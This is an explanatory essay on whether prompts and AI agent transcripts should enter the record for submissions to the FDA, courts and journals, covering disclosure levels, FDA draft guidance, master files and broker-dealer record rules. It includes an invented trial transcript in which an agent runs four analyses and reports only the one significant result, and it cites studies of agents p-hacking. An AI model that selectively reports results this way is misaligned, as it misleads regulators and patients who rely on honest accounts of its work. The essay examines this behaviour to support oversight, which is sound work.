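# Should prompts and agent transcripts be part of the record when AI-assisted evidence goes to agencies, courts and journals?

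## What a record of AI use contains and what it is for

Companies, lawyers, officials and researchers now use AI systems to search documents, analyse data and draft reports, many of which go to decision-makers such as drug regulators, judges and journal editors. In a survey from February and March 2026, cited in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, regularly used AI systems that write and run code. The recipient of an AI-assisted report normally gets the finished report and perhaps the data. The author usually keeps the instructions given to the AI system and the log of what the system did next.

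Those who want agencies, courts and journals to require prompts and agent transcripts too argue that readers cannot judge some results without knowing how the author reached them. Objectors reply that transcripts can run to more text than anyone will read, and that prompts may contain trade secrets or reveal what a client told a lawyer. Transcripts may also hold personal details about patients, customers or the people who typed the questions. Objectors also warn that authors who expect strangers to read their prompts may stop asking frank questions or hide that they use AI.

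### Prompts, agents and transcripts

A prompt is the instruction or question that a person or program gives to an AI model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in advance, that the model receives along with every question. Microsoft's guide for designers, *System prompt engineering*, describes this text as running behind the scenes and shaping every response. The person who types a question may never see it.

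An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as file search or code execution. The model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. An agent transcript is the log of such a run, with its prompts, outputs, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, several of whom work at the British and American government institutes that test AI, also count timestamps and error codes as part of a log in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). They note that access to the reasoning depends on the model and the setup, so one complete transcript can contain much less than another.

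Even with a log, it can be hard to establish what input the model received. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that in tests of agents the starting instructions come from whoever set the task, the software around the model, and the company that supplies the model.

The description should also include the model version and settings. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format for agents that write software, with separate fields for the model the user requested and the model that ran, since a general product name can refer to any of several dated versions. Settings include how much the output may vary between runs. The US Department of the Interior (2026) warns staff in its generative AI policy that the same input may produce different outputs, and that settings in some tools can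 reduce this variation without making the output more reliable.

### Three routes into the record

The record is the material a decision-maker has, or can demand, when judging a submission. Prompts and transcripts can enter it in three ways.

Filing means sending the material to the agency, court or journal as part of the submission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, already asks for ordinary computer code in this way. Its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (FDA, 2025) recommends that every sponsor, meaning the company or person responsible for a drug application or clinical trial, send the source code behind its primary and secondary efficacy analyses, name the software version and explain how it filled in missing values. Material that an agency receives can become part of the administrative record, which is the material a US agency had before it when it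 made a decision and which a court uses to review that decision. FDA's definition, in the eCFR's *§ 10.3 Definitions*, is narrower and covers only the documents in the file on which the Commissioner relies to support the action. A transcript that was in the file but played no part in the decision would not be part of the record under that definition.

Retention means keeping material so that an inspector, court or editor can ask for it later. US federal agencies have a duty to retain their own papers, and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* covers AI inputs, outputs, data and audit trails. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports that, under the memo of 21 August 2026, using AI does not in itself create a federal record, and whether material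 is a record depends on how staff created, kept and used it.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant material. Under Rule 26, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, a party may obtain any relevant, unprivileged material if the request is proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the burden and expense against the likely benefit. The same rule requires most hired experts to disclose the facts or data they considered, and two US cases concern experts' prompts. Unlike filing and retention, discovery doesn't depend on anyone having planned for it, so the other side can seek any log that someone happened to keep, though usually not one that was never kept.

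Some material is protected from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client made for legal advice. Work product, which *Article V. Privileges* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines as material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial, is ordinarily protected too. The other side can still obtain it by showing a substantial need and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship, but the court must then shield the lawyer's opinions and theories. A judge can also issue a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. For example, the order can let the other side see a trade secret only under set conditions.

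A party that deliberately waives privilege by disclosing a document to a federal agency may also lose protection for undisclosed documents on the same subject, if fairness requires considering them together. Someone who files three carefully chosen privileged prompts therefore risks losing protection for related prompts they left out.

### Six levels of disclosure

Rules and practices differ in how much they demand. Six levels are enough to compare them:

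- **Level 0:** the author discloses nothing.
- **Level 1:** the author states that he or she used AI.
- **Level 2:** the author names the tool, its version and the purpose.
- **Level 3:** the author discloses the prompts.
- **Level 4:** the author retains the full transcripts and can produce them on request.
- **Level 5:** the author files the full transcripts.

Levels 4 and 5 involve the same documents but differ in who holds them when the decision is made. A firm may also keep everything while telling its readers nothing, so the same practice can be at level 4 for an inspector and level 0 for the public.

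Research journals have a comparable scale for data and code. *New Preprint Introduces Major Update to the TOP Guidelines*, from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes open research, describes three steps: authors disclose whether material is available, they share and cite it, and a party independent of them certifies it. None of the six levels includes an equivalent of certification, so even at level 5 the recipient knows only that someone sent the transcripts.

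### An invented trial

The trial in this example is invented. A company tests a painkiller on 400 patients, half of whom take a placebo, and measures pain on a scale from 0 to 10 after twelve weeks. By then 62 patients have dropped out, 41 of them from the drug group, so their final scores are missing. The company's plan for the trial did not fix how to treat missing scores. A statistician gives the data to an agent, which produces this transcript:

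| Line | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | Analyse clinical data for the company. Lead with the clearest evidence of benefit. |
| 2 | Prompt | Estimate the drug's effect on pain at week 12. Some final scores are missing. Choose a suitable method and draft the results paragraph. |
| 3 | Tool call and result | Analysis A, only patients with a final score: 0.38 points less pain on the drug, p = 0.09 |
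| 4 | Tool call and result | Analysis B, missing scores estimated from similar patients: 0.34 points, p = 0.13 |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Analysis C, missing scores in the drug group estimated from placebo patients: 0.27 points, p = 0.22 |
| 6 | Tool call and result | Analysis D, last recorded score stands in for each missing score: 0.46 points, p = 0.03 |
| 7 | Visible reasoning | D is an established method and its result is significant. Report D. |
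| 8 | Output | The drug reduced pain by 0.46 points compared with placebo (p = 0.03). For patients without a final score we used the last recorded score. |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and researchers by convention call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Only analysis D meets that threshold. It could overstate the drug's benefit if patients felt better early on and then left because of side effects, because it counts relief that they may no longer have had.

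At level 0 the regulator's reviewer reads line 8, and everything in line 8 is true. If the company also files its code, the reviewer can rerun analysis D and get 0.46 again, but that won't reveal A, B or C. Real reviewers have trouble with this too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave different agents opposite beliefs about a question, then had each agent run 100 analyses of a real dataset and pick one to report. The agents reached divergent, often opposing conclusions. Reviewers then received a summary about as detailed as a published paper. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts passed 78%.

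Level 1 adds little, since a company that used AI only to correct its spelling could make the same statement. At level 2 the reviewer learns which agent and version did the main analysis, which is useful because agents differ. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. A sound test of a hypothesis fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time.

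At level 3, the reviewer sees a motive only if "the prompts" include line 1. Line 2 alone looks harmless, though it does show that the company left the choice of method to the agent. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the belief was likewise in the system prompt, as one short paragraph, and every agent also had the same instruction to use its "best statistical judgment". A disclosure rule that excluded system prompts would have left out the only thing that differed.

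Still, a slanted prompt is weak evidence of a slanted result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. A reviewer who saw only lines 1 and 2 could wrongly suspect the company and could not tell whether the agent had run one analysis or forty.

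Lines 3 to 7 settle that. At level 4, an inspector who asks for the log finds that three of the four analyses missed the threshold. But the inspector needs a reason to ask, and line 8 doesn't give one. At level 5, the reviewer has all eight lines before deciding, but a real run can take thousands of steps, and somebody has to find the equivalent of line 7 among them.

### Understanding a result and checking it

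A reader can use a record of AI use to understand how the author reached a result and to check whether the result is valid. Different parts of the record serve each purpose.

To understand what happened, the order of events matters more than anyone's motive. Line 7 is unusually frank, but the problem would be the same without it. Gunsilius and colleagues stress that selection need not be deliberate, because looking at the data, trying alternatives and revising are enough to make the reported p-value too small. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) isolates the effect of timing in a related experiment. Eleven language models searched for the best way to analyse 240 experiments, none of which contained a real effect. When they searched on the complete data, they reported a false positive in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. When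 each model had to commit to its method before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. A reader can tell from a timestamped transcript, but not from the final code, whether the method was chosen before the data arrived.

Preregistration is an older safeguard in which researchers write down their analysis plan before they collect data. It suits a drug trial well because the patients' scores do not exist when the company writes the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that it protects less in research built on language models, because the model is always available and a researcher can run the analysis, inspect the result and revise at will.

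The Center for Open Science distinguishes two kinds of checking. One confirms that shared data and code reproduce the reported numbers. The other confirms that the final report matches the registration, the protocol and the analysis plan, and that it acknowledges any departures. FDA's request for code serves the first purpose. In the invented trial, the first check succeeds, but the second can't be done because the plan left the choice of method open.

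A reader could also run the agent again. One rerun proves little, since the same prompt may lead to a different analysis, but Gunsilius and colleagues have built a test out of many. They reset the agent and replay it on random portions of the data, then count how often it chooses the same analysis again. They compare how often it does so when that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally with how often it does so overall:

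λ = (how often the agent picks D when D looks favourable) ÷ (how often it picks D overall)

If the agent's choice does not depend on the results, λ is 1 and the reported p-value needs no correction. Otherwise, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. In one application, to survey data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. That multiplier would raise the invented trial's p-value from 0.03 to about 0.07, and the drug's benefit would no longer count as significant.

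The replay requires the data, every prompt, the model version and the settings, but not the original transcript. A sponsor at level 3 that also gave the version and settings could therefore support this check while filing far less than level 5 requires. The method works only if someone still has access to the same model and the author wrote the prompts without looking at the results. If the statistician had seen analysis A fail and then typed a second prompt asking for another method, the replay would not correct for that choice, and a reader would need the whole sequence of prompts, with their times, to notice it.

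## FDA rules for AI in drug submissions

The painkiller company in the invented trial would send its results to FDA. The agency's main document on AI in such submissions is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance that FDA published for comment in January 2025 and had not finalized by early December 2026. It covers AI models that produce information or data to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. FDA guidance is not binding, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

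When FDA wrote its draft guidance, it had already received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page of the agency's drug centre. Agents that can analyse a whole trial came later, and the draft suits the AI of those years, which mostly predicted a number or sorted cases into groups.

### The seven steps and model risk

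The draft centers on credibility, which FDA defines as trust, supported by evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. A sponsor establishes credibility in seven steps, and FDA illustrates steps 1 to 3 with two made-up products.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk, based on laboratory values and other baseline data, and to send those people home. Drug B comes in multidose vials, and its manufacturer wants to use an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images.

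In step 1 the sponsor states the question, such as which participants can go home or whether the vials hold the right volume. In step 2 it defines the context of use. For drug A, the model sorts participants into high and low risk, and that result alone determines who goes home. For drug B, the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model isn't the only check.

In step 3 the sponsor assesses model risk by combining two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the answer is wrong, regardless of how the sponsor uses the model. For drug A both ratings are high, since a wrong prediction could leave someone without proper treatment during a life-threatening reaction, so the model risk is high. For drug B the consequence is also high, because a wrong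 volume can lead to medication errors, but the batch samples keep the model's influence low, so FDA rates the model risk as medium. FDA provides a grid in which risk rises with either rating, but no formula, and treats placement on the grid as a matter of expert judgement.

The invented painkiller trial would probably get a high risk rating. The agent chose the method and produced the only estimate in the results paragraph, and a wrong answer could lead to the sale of a drug that doesn't relieve pain. If the company's statisticians had also run an analysis specified before the data came in, the agent would have had less influence and the risk would have been lower.

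FDA bases the amount of documentation it requests on the model's risk rating. For some low-risk models, it may request very little about the model, its data and its tests. For high-risk models, it may request all the information on its list, and more if the context of use calls for it.

### What a sponsor describes, submits and keeps

Steps 4 to 7 cover the evidence and the documents.

| Step | What the sponsor does | Where the material goes |
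|---|---|---|
| 4 | Writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility | Depends on the model, its use and how the sponsor consults FDA. A plan for early consultation should contain at least the results of steps 1 to 3 and the proposed tests |
| 5 | Carries out the plan | No separate document |
| 6 | Reports the results and any departures from the plan | Either into the submission or a meeting package, or into the company's files for FDA to request, for example at an inspection. The sponsor should discuss with FDA which it will be |
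| 7 | Judges whether the model is adequate for its context of use | If the sponsor or FDA finds it inadequate, the sponsor can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or give up the use |

Step 4 has the longest list. The sponsor describes the model's inputs and outputs, its architecture and parameters, and the reason for choosing this approach. It explains where the development data came from and how it processed them. If the sponsor started from a pre-trained model, it names the data used to train that model and explains how it obtained the model. It also describes how it tracked software versions, how it kept test data separate from development data, and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, FDA wants the evaluation to cover their combined performance.

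The draft mentions neither prompts nor agent transcripts. The closest item is the description of inputs, since a prompt is an input in the ordinary sense. But a sponsor could satisfy that item by writing that the agent received the trial data and an instruction to estimate the effect at week 12. That description would leave out the system prompt in the invented trial, including its request to lead with the clearest evidence of benefit. The draft would still allow a reviewer to ask for a high-risk model's prompts as further information.

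Much of the list also suits an agent badly. A sponsor that rents a commercial language model usually can't describe the training data or the parameters, because the supplier doesn't publish them. The items the sponsor can fill in mostly don't cover what went wrong in the painkiller example. Test data show whether a model's answers match known outcomes, but the painkiller agent made four correct calculations and then picked one after seeing the results. A credibility report on that agent could be accurate and complete without mentioning analyses A, B and C, because FDA asks in step 6 for departures from the plan for testing the model, which is separate from the trial's analysis plan.

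One suggestion in step 4 does come close, where FDA notes that repeatability studies may help measure the uncertainty in a model's output. The replay test that Gunsilius and colleagues built is a repeatability study, and a sponsor that had kept its exact prompts could offer one as credibility evidence.

FDA also lets companies hold documents other than the credibility report themselves. For safety monitoring after a drug goes on sale, companies generally keep their procedures and produce them on request. In manufacturing, detailed plans for maintaining a model stay in the site's quality system, and the application contains a summary. US securities regulation also relies on retention for inspection. Retention would reach level 4 on the disclosure scale if the company kept its transcripts with the other documents, but the draft contains no request to do so.

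### An agent that analyses the data and writes the report

The draft doesn't cover drug discovery. It also leaves out AI that a company uses for operational efficiency, such as for internal workflows, resource allocation or drafting a regulatory submission, as long as the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

The invented trial is a hard test of that condition. Its statistician asked in one prompt for a suitable method, an estimate and a draft paragraph. The estimate is meant to support a decision about effectiveness, so it falls within the draft guidance. Writing the paragraph looks like a drafting task, but the paragraph reports analysis D and omits the other three. The system prompt reads as an instruction about style, but it could have influenced which analysis the agent chose. The better reading is that the draft guidance covers the whole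 run, since the exclusion depends on the effect of the AI's work and not on what the company calls the task.

A company could try to split the work by having its statisticians run all four analyses in ordinary software and giving the output to an agent that only drafts the results section. If the agent then reports only D, every number is right, but the agent has chosen which result to report while writing. FDA doesn't explain whether selective reporting by a drafting tool affects "the reliability of results". It should count, because it would mislead readers in the same way as before.

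A company could also argue in good faith that the draft doesn't apply when an AI agent only writes code. If the agent writes a program in R, a language for statistics, the program calculates the drug's effect and a reviewer can rerun it, so the company could say that its AI model produced no data. The painkiller agent worked this way, making each analysis a tool call, and the harm came from its freedom to choose among the results.

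Hogan Lovells' *Practical considerations for using AI in analyzing clinical data*, a law firm's guide for drug companies, lists uses of AI that the firm considers low-risk. They include writing background sections, cover letters and executive summaries of study reports that people prepared by traditional methods, provided that qualified staff review the text and take responsibility for it. The firm concedes that it can be hard to distinguish a drafting assistant from a tool with a central role in the analysis. The sponsor makes that judgment first, and if it regards its agent as a drafting tool, it has no reason under FDA's draft guidance to tell the agency about it, although FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

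FDA applies its existing quality rules to AI-written documents that come to its attention. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA knew about the agents because the firm had told its inspectors. The letter, quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *Won’t Get Fooled Again*, said that the firm must review such documents for accuracy and compliance, and that its failure to do so broke an ordinary manufacturing rule about the duties of the quality control unit. RAPS's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* adds that an investigator objected to the firm's excessive dependence on AI. In the quoted passage, FDA requires human review of the finished documents but does not ask for the agents' instructions or logs.

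### Where the draft stands, and the ten principles

In June 2026, FDA's page for the draft guidance still carried the label "Not for implementation". FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), the drug centre's list of planned documents, covers new and revised drafts, so it gives no date for a final version of an existing one. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the July update added a related document on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, though the centre isn't bound to follow its list.

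Staff changes make the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have left. Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's contact person for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide work on AI. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. People searching for the rules may come across a new term, because FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order. Its page on the subject links to the drug centre's older AI page.

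FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have agreed on ten principles for using AI to generate evidence at every stage of a drug's life. McMullen (2026), who directs FDA's China office, announced them on 14 January. According to *Model Behavior*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, they apply to sponsors and also to contract research organisations, software and data vendors, and other partners in regulated work.

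The principle on data governance and documentation matters most for prompts and transcripts. It calls for a detailed, traceable and verifiable record of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions. Choosing analysis D over analyses A, B and C is an analytical decision, so a company that followed this principle would have to document it. An agent transcript or a careful note by the statistician could serve. The principles don't specify a form or require anyone to send the record to a regulator. They are a foundation for later good-practice standards, and neither agency can yet cite a sponsor for violating them.

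### Analysis programs and audit trails

Drug companies already document computer work for FDA in two other ways, by sending analysis programs and by keeping audit trails.

Under the FDA's technical guide on study data, sponsors include the code for their main efficacy analyses in the submission, before anyone has questioned it. But that code covers only the analyses they reported.

Part 11 of FDA's regulations, which is binding, unlike the guide, covers electronic records that other FDA rules require a company to keep or submit. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operator actions that create, change or delete these records. Changes must not hide earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself, and FDA may inspect and copy it.

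Software produces both agent transcripts and audit trails as the work happens, recording events in order without relying on anyone's memory. But an audit trail tracks changes to a record, and the painkiller agent changed nothing when it read the trial data and ran its four analyses. If the company saved only the final paragraph in its document system, a flawless audit trail could contain just one relevant entry, for the creation of that paragraph. The transcript would fall under Part 11 if it counted as a record that another FDA rule requires, but no FDA guidance settles whether it does.

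Current legal advice could push transcripts further from the official files. Hogan Lovells considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to validate a general-purpose commercial AI tool by the traditional Part 11 methods, because suppliers update their models outside the customer's control, the reasoning is opaque, and the same input can lead to different outputs. For drafting work, the firm therefore recommends keeping the official regulated records in a validated document system and never using the AI tool for that purpose. This is a sensible way to protect the official documents, but it leaves the most informative log of what the AI did outside the system with the strictest record-keeping rules.

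The same industry lawyers give different advice on using AI for analysis. They expect FDA to look closely at how, by whom and in what context a company generated and reviewed AI outputs. They tell sponsors to write access to audit trails and change histories into their contracts with AI vendors, so that these records are available for inspections and submissions. FDA has not made this a requirement, but a sponsor that follows the advice could hand over a transcript.

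### Whether a prompt resembles a statistical program

If FDA already wants the code, a request for prompts might look like a small extension. Like a program, a prompt is written by someone at the company to tell a computer what to do with the trial data. It is usually short and easy to send, and it can contain a choice that favours the drug.

A prompt is less useful to a reviewer than a statistical program. The program specifies every step, so running it on the same data in the same software gives the same number. Hogan Lovells contrasts AI tools with established statistical software on this basis, because a reviewer using the software can read the assumptions in the code and reproduce the output. A prompt specifies only what its writer chose to include, and rerunning it may give a different result. Once a supplier withdraws a model version, nobody can rerun the prompt on that version.

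| | Statistical program | Prompt | Agent transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the method | Completely | As far as the writer specified it | Contains the method the agent chose |
| Same result when rerun | Yes, with the same data and software | Not always | Not meant for rerunning |
| Reveals discarded analyses | No | No | Yes, if the log is complete |
| FDA guidance for drugs asks for it | Yes, for the main efficacy analyses | No | No |

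When an agent runs an analysis, the code it writes corresponds to the statistical program, and a sponsor can submit that code under the existing guide. The prompt is closer to an analysis plan, since both specify what to estimate and how much freedom the analyst has. Reviewers already use the analysis plan to judge whether a sponsor chose its method before or after seeing the results, and a dated prompt could help them do the same.

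One objection is that companies also give their human statisticians instructions, by e-mail or in person, and FDA doesn't ask for those. This is a reasonable argument against demanding every prompt in every project. But a statistician can explain a choice to an inspector months later, while an agent may no longer exist in the same version. An agent can also run a hundred analyses of one dataset in a fraction of the time a person would need, as Miao and colleagues' agents did. It can therefore select from far more results than a reviewer would expect from a one-sentence description of the method.

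FDA's device centre has come closer to treating prompts as something it needs to know about. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes prompts among the components whose modification can change how a device behaves, according to a law firm's account, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Under one approach in the paper, the manufacturer would retest the device after such a change and compare the results with those from before approval. A device's prompts are part of the product and stay in use after the sale, whereas a statistician's prompt may run only once. Even so, a device maker that changes one sentence of a prompt would have to consider whether the product is still the one FDA assessed, and the drug draft has no equivalent.

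### Trade secrets and master files

Companies may object that prompts contain trade secrets. A contractor may have spent years refining the instructions its agent uses to classify side effects, and a sponsor may mention an unpublished compound or its strategy for the next trial in a prompt.

Confidentiality is a much stronger objection to publishing prompts and transcripts than to filing them with FDA. Sponsors already send the agency their manufacturing processes and unpublished trial data, and federal law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets. Some risk remains because FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, and competitors could read a reviewer's discussion of a prompt if FDA failed to redact it. Patient privacy is also less of a concern here than elsewhere because, although tool results in a transcript may reproduce individual patients' data, FDA normally receives the patient-level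 dataset anyway.

At least one device maker has shown its prompts to FDA. Innolitics' *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond*, a consultancy's page, contains material from a pre-submission, a package a company sends the agency for early feedback. The accompanying video spends almost five minutes on a prompt that makes a language model answer yes-or-no questions, and over a minute on another that strips out health information and cyberattacks. Although the video gives an overview of the prompts rather than their full text, the example suggests that at least some companies value FDA's feedback more than keeping their prompts secret.

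A separate problem is that a sponsor often doesn't know the standing instructions of an AI service it rents, and the supplier may refuse to reveal them to a customer who could become a competitor. FDA has long handled this kind of secrecy between companies with the master file. A supplier sends its confidential information directly to the agency and authorises a customer to refer to the file in an application. FDA's reviewers read the file when they assess the application, but the customer never sees it. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that makes gel capsules and doesn't want to share its ingredients or process with the drug makers that buy them. FDA needs those details to assess any drug in the capsule, and gets them directly from the capsule maker.

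In the August 2026 discussion paper, FDA's device centre asks whether companies behind foundation models, general-purpose AI models that others build products on, could file such documents voluntarily. MedTech Dive says they are needed because, when a device maker builds on another company's model, both the device maker and FDA may find it hard to know how the model works. According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known limitations and failure modes, safety guardrails, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions model cards, the short fact sheets that developers publish with their models, as one possible format. A file wouldn't amount to approval of the model for any medical use, as Applied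 Clinical Trials (2026) points out, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The proposal is a long way from being policy. FDA says the paper is for discussion only and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches in it. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington notes that FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019 and that the main guidance documents followed years later. The current paper also covers devices, not drugs, although Covington sees a similarity between its way of grading risk and the grid in the drug draft.

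If FDA extended the idea to drug submissions, a sponsor could answer step 4's questions about a commercial model's training data and parameters by pointing to the supplier's file. The supplier could also include its own system prompt, which the sponsor has no other way of providing, though Hall Render's list doesn't include system prompts.

Master files protect a supplier's secrets from its customer, so they would not cover the sponsor's own prompts. The sponsor can send those to FDA in confidence with the rest of its application, so master files give it no reason to withhold them. The painkiller statistician's prompt would either go into the submission or stay in the company's files, and today the company can decide which unless FDA asks.

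Contractors' prompts fall in between. Suppose the painkiller company had hired a research firm that uses the same agent prompt for all its customers and shows it to none of them. The prompt would be a supplier's trade secret, like the recipe for the capsule, so a master file would suit it well. FDA could read the instruction to lead with the clearest evidence of benefit even though the sponsor had never seen it. The reviewer would still have to confirm that the version on file was the one that ran on the trial data, so the sponsor would need a log showing the date of the run and the prompt version used.

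A master file also describes a product in general, so a supplier could not include the transcript of a particular use, such as the painkiller run, in advance. The entry on audit logs would help a little. If a model supplier told FDA that its service gives every customer a full log, a reviewer would know that the sponsor could have kept the transcript and could ask to see it.

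## Broker-dealers and retention without filing

US securities regulators have brokerage firms keep most of what they write for inspection instead of filing it, as FDA allows for some documents. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. It sends them financial reports but keeps its e-mails, order records and manuals for examiners, who may never ask to see them. If prompts and agent transcripts count as records of this kind, broker-dealers should already be at level 4 on the disclosure scale.

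### What firms must keep, and how

SEC Rule 17a-3, in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, lists the records a firm must create. Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets how long the firm must preserve them and adds other papers. Five entries matter most for AI:

| What the firm must keep | Minimum period | AI material it could cover |
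|---|---|---|
| A daily list of all trades | 6 years | Trades that an agent made |
| A memorandum of every order or other instruction to buy or sell a security | 3 years | An agent's orders, and perhaps the prompt behind them |
| Communications sent or received that relate to the firm's "business as such", including inter-office memoranda | 3 years | A customer chatbot's answers, and perhaps employees' prompts |
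| Reports used to look for unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months | A surveillance agent's reports, and perhaps its prompts |
| Compliance and supervisory manuals, with every revision | Until 3 years after the firm stops using them | A procedure that a chatbot drafted |

FINRA's Rule 4511 adds a default of six years for records that FINRA requires without stating a period.

A broker-dealer's electronic archive must either keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, complete enough to re-create the original, or store records in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase. The audit trail is much like the one FDA's rules require of drug companies. When an SEC representative asks for records, the firm must promptly hand over complete, legible copies. This duty covers any other records that the SEC has the power to examine, even those the firm had no duty to save.

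### Prompts, answers and tool calls

None of these provisions mentions AI, so their effect depends on what the AI was used for. A chatbot that talks to customers is the clearest case. FINRA's published answers on its advertising rules make firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on who receives it, and that the firm must review and retain it accordingly.

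A trading agent places orders through tool calls, and the order rule applies to them as it would to a human trader's orders. The firm needs a memorandum of each order, even one that never went through, with its terms, any change or cancellation, the times the firm received and transmitted it, and the employee responsible for the account. The rule also covers instructions between employees. A trader who tells an agent to sell half of a holding by noon has arguably given such an instruction, and the firm would then need a record of it. A prompt telling the agent to look for undervalued companies probably wouldn't count, although it might explain the resulting trades better than the memorandum does.

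The provision on reports of unusual account activity comes closest to a duty to keep prompts. A firm need not store these reports if it can produce them on request. But if it has changed its computer system in the past 18 months and can no longer reproduce a report in any format, it must give the examiner a record of the parameters that generated it. A surveillance agent's prompt serves the same purpose as those parameters. Since the same prompt can produce a different report the next day, a firm that uses an agent would be wise to save both the reports and the prompts.

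Employees' everyday prompts are much harder to classify, and most AI use at these firms produces such prompts. In FINRA's survey of its members, the most common use of generative AI was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

### The compliance officer's chatbot

In *AI Prompts and Responses* (Business Law Today, June 2026), Diamond and Sheridan describe a hypothetical case. A broker-dealer asks a compliance officer to write a procedure for reviewing the securities transactions of people who work for the firm. The officer drafts it with a personal ChatGPT account, refines it over several exchanges and gives the result to the firm, which adopts it. The procedure lacks key elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, the officer admits using ChatGPT and keeping neither the prompts nor the answers. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and to supervise the officer.

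The firm clearly had to keep the finished procedure, but it had to keep the exchange with ChatGPT only if the messages were "communications" and related to the firm's "business as such".

A prompt might not be a communication. People communicate with other people, and typing a request into a chatbot resembles searching a database or adding up a column in a spreadsheet, neither of which creates a record that firms must keep. The rule covers some one-sided writing, but it lists only inter-office memoranda and communications, and the SEC could have listed more.

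Diamond and Sheridan also give arguments for the opposite view. One is that the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may read it. This argument is weak, because it would also cover web searches and would not apply if the firm ran the model on its own computers. Their argument from the purpose of the rule is better. The exchange served as the officer's working papers and could show an examiner how carefully the officer had worked. If the officer had e-mailed the same questions to a junior colleague, the firm would have had to keep any e-mails that related to its business. The comparison with a colleague gets stronger as firms treat agents like staff. According to Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), BNY, a large bank, has 134 "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers. An instruction to one of them looks much like an inter-office memorandum.

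The officer could also argue that a compliance procedure isn't part of the firm's "business as such", since the business is trading securities. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a law firm's survey, notes that nobody has defined the phrase, and Rule 17a-4 specifies only that it includes trading in one kind of derivative. But in February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar argument in *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, where the firm contended that it did not have to keep text messages about compliance matters and outside sales, and that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague.

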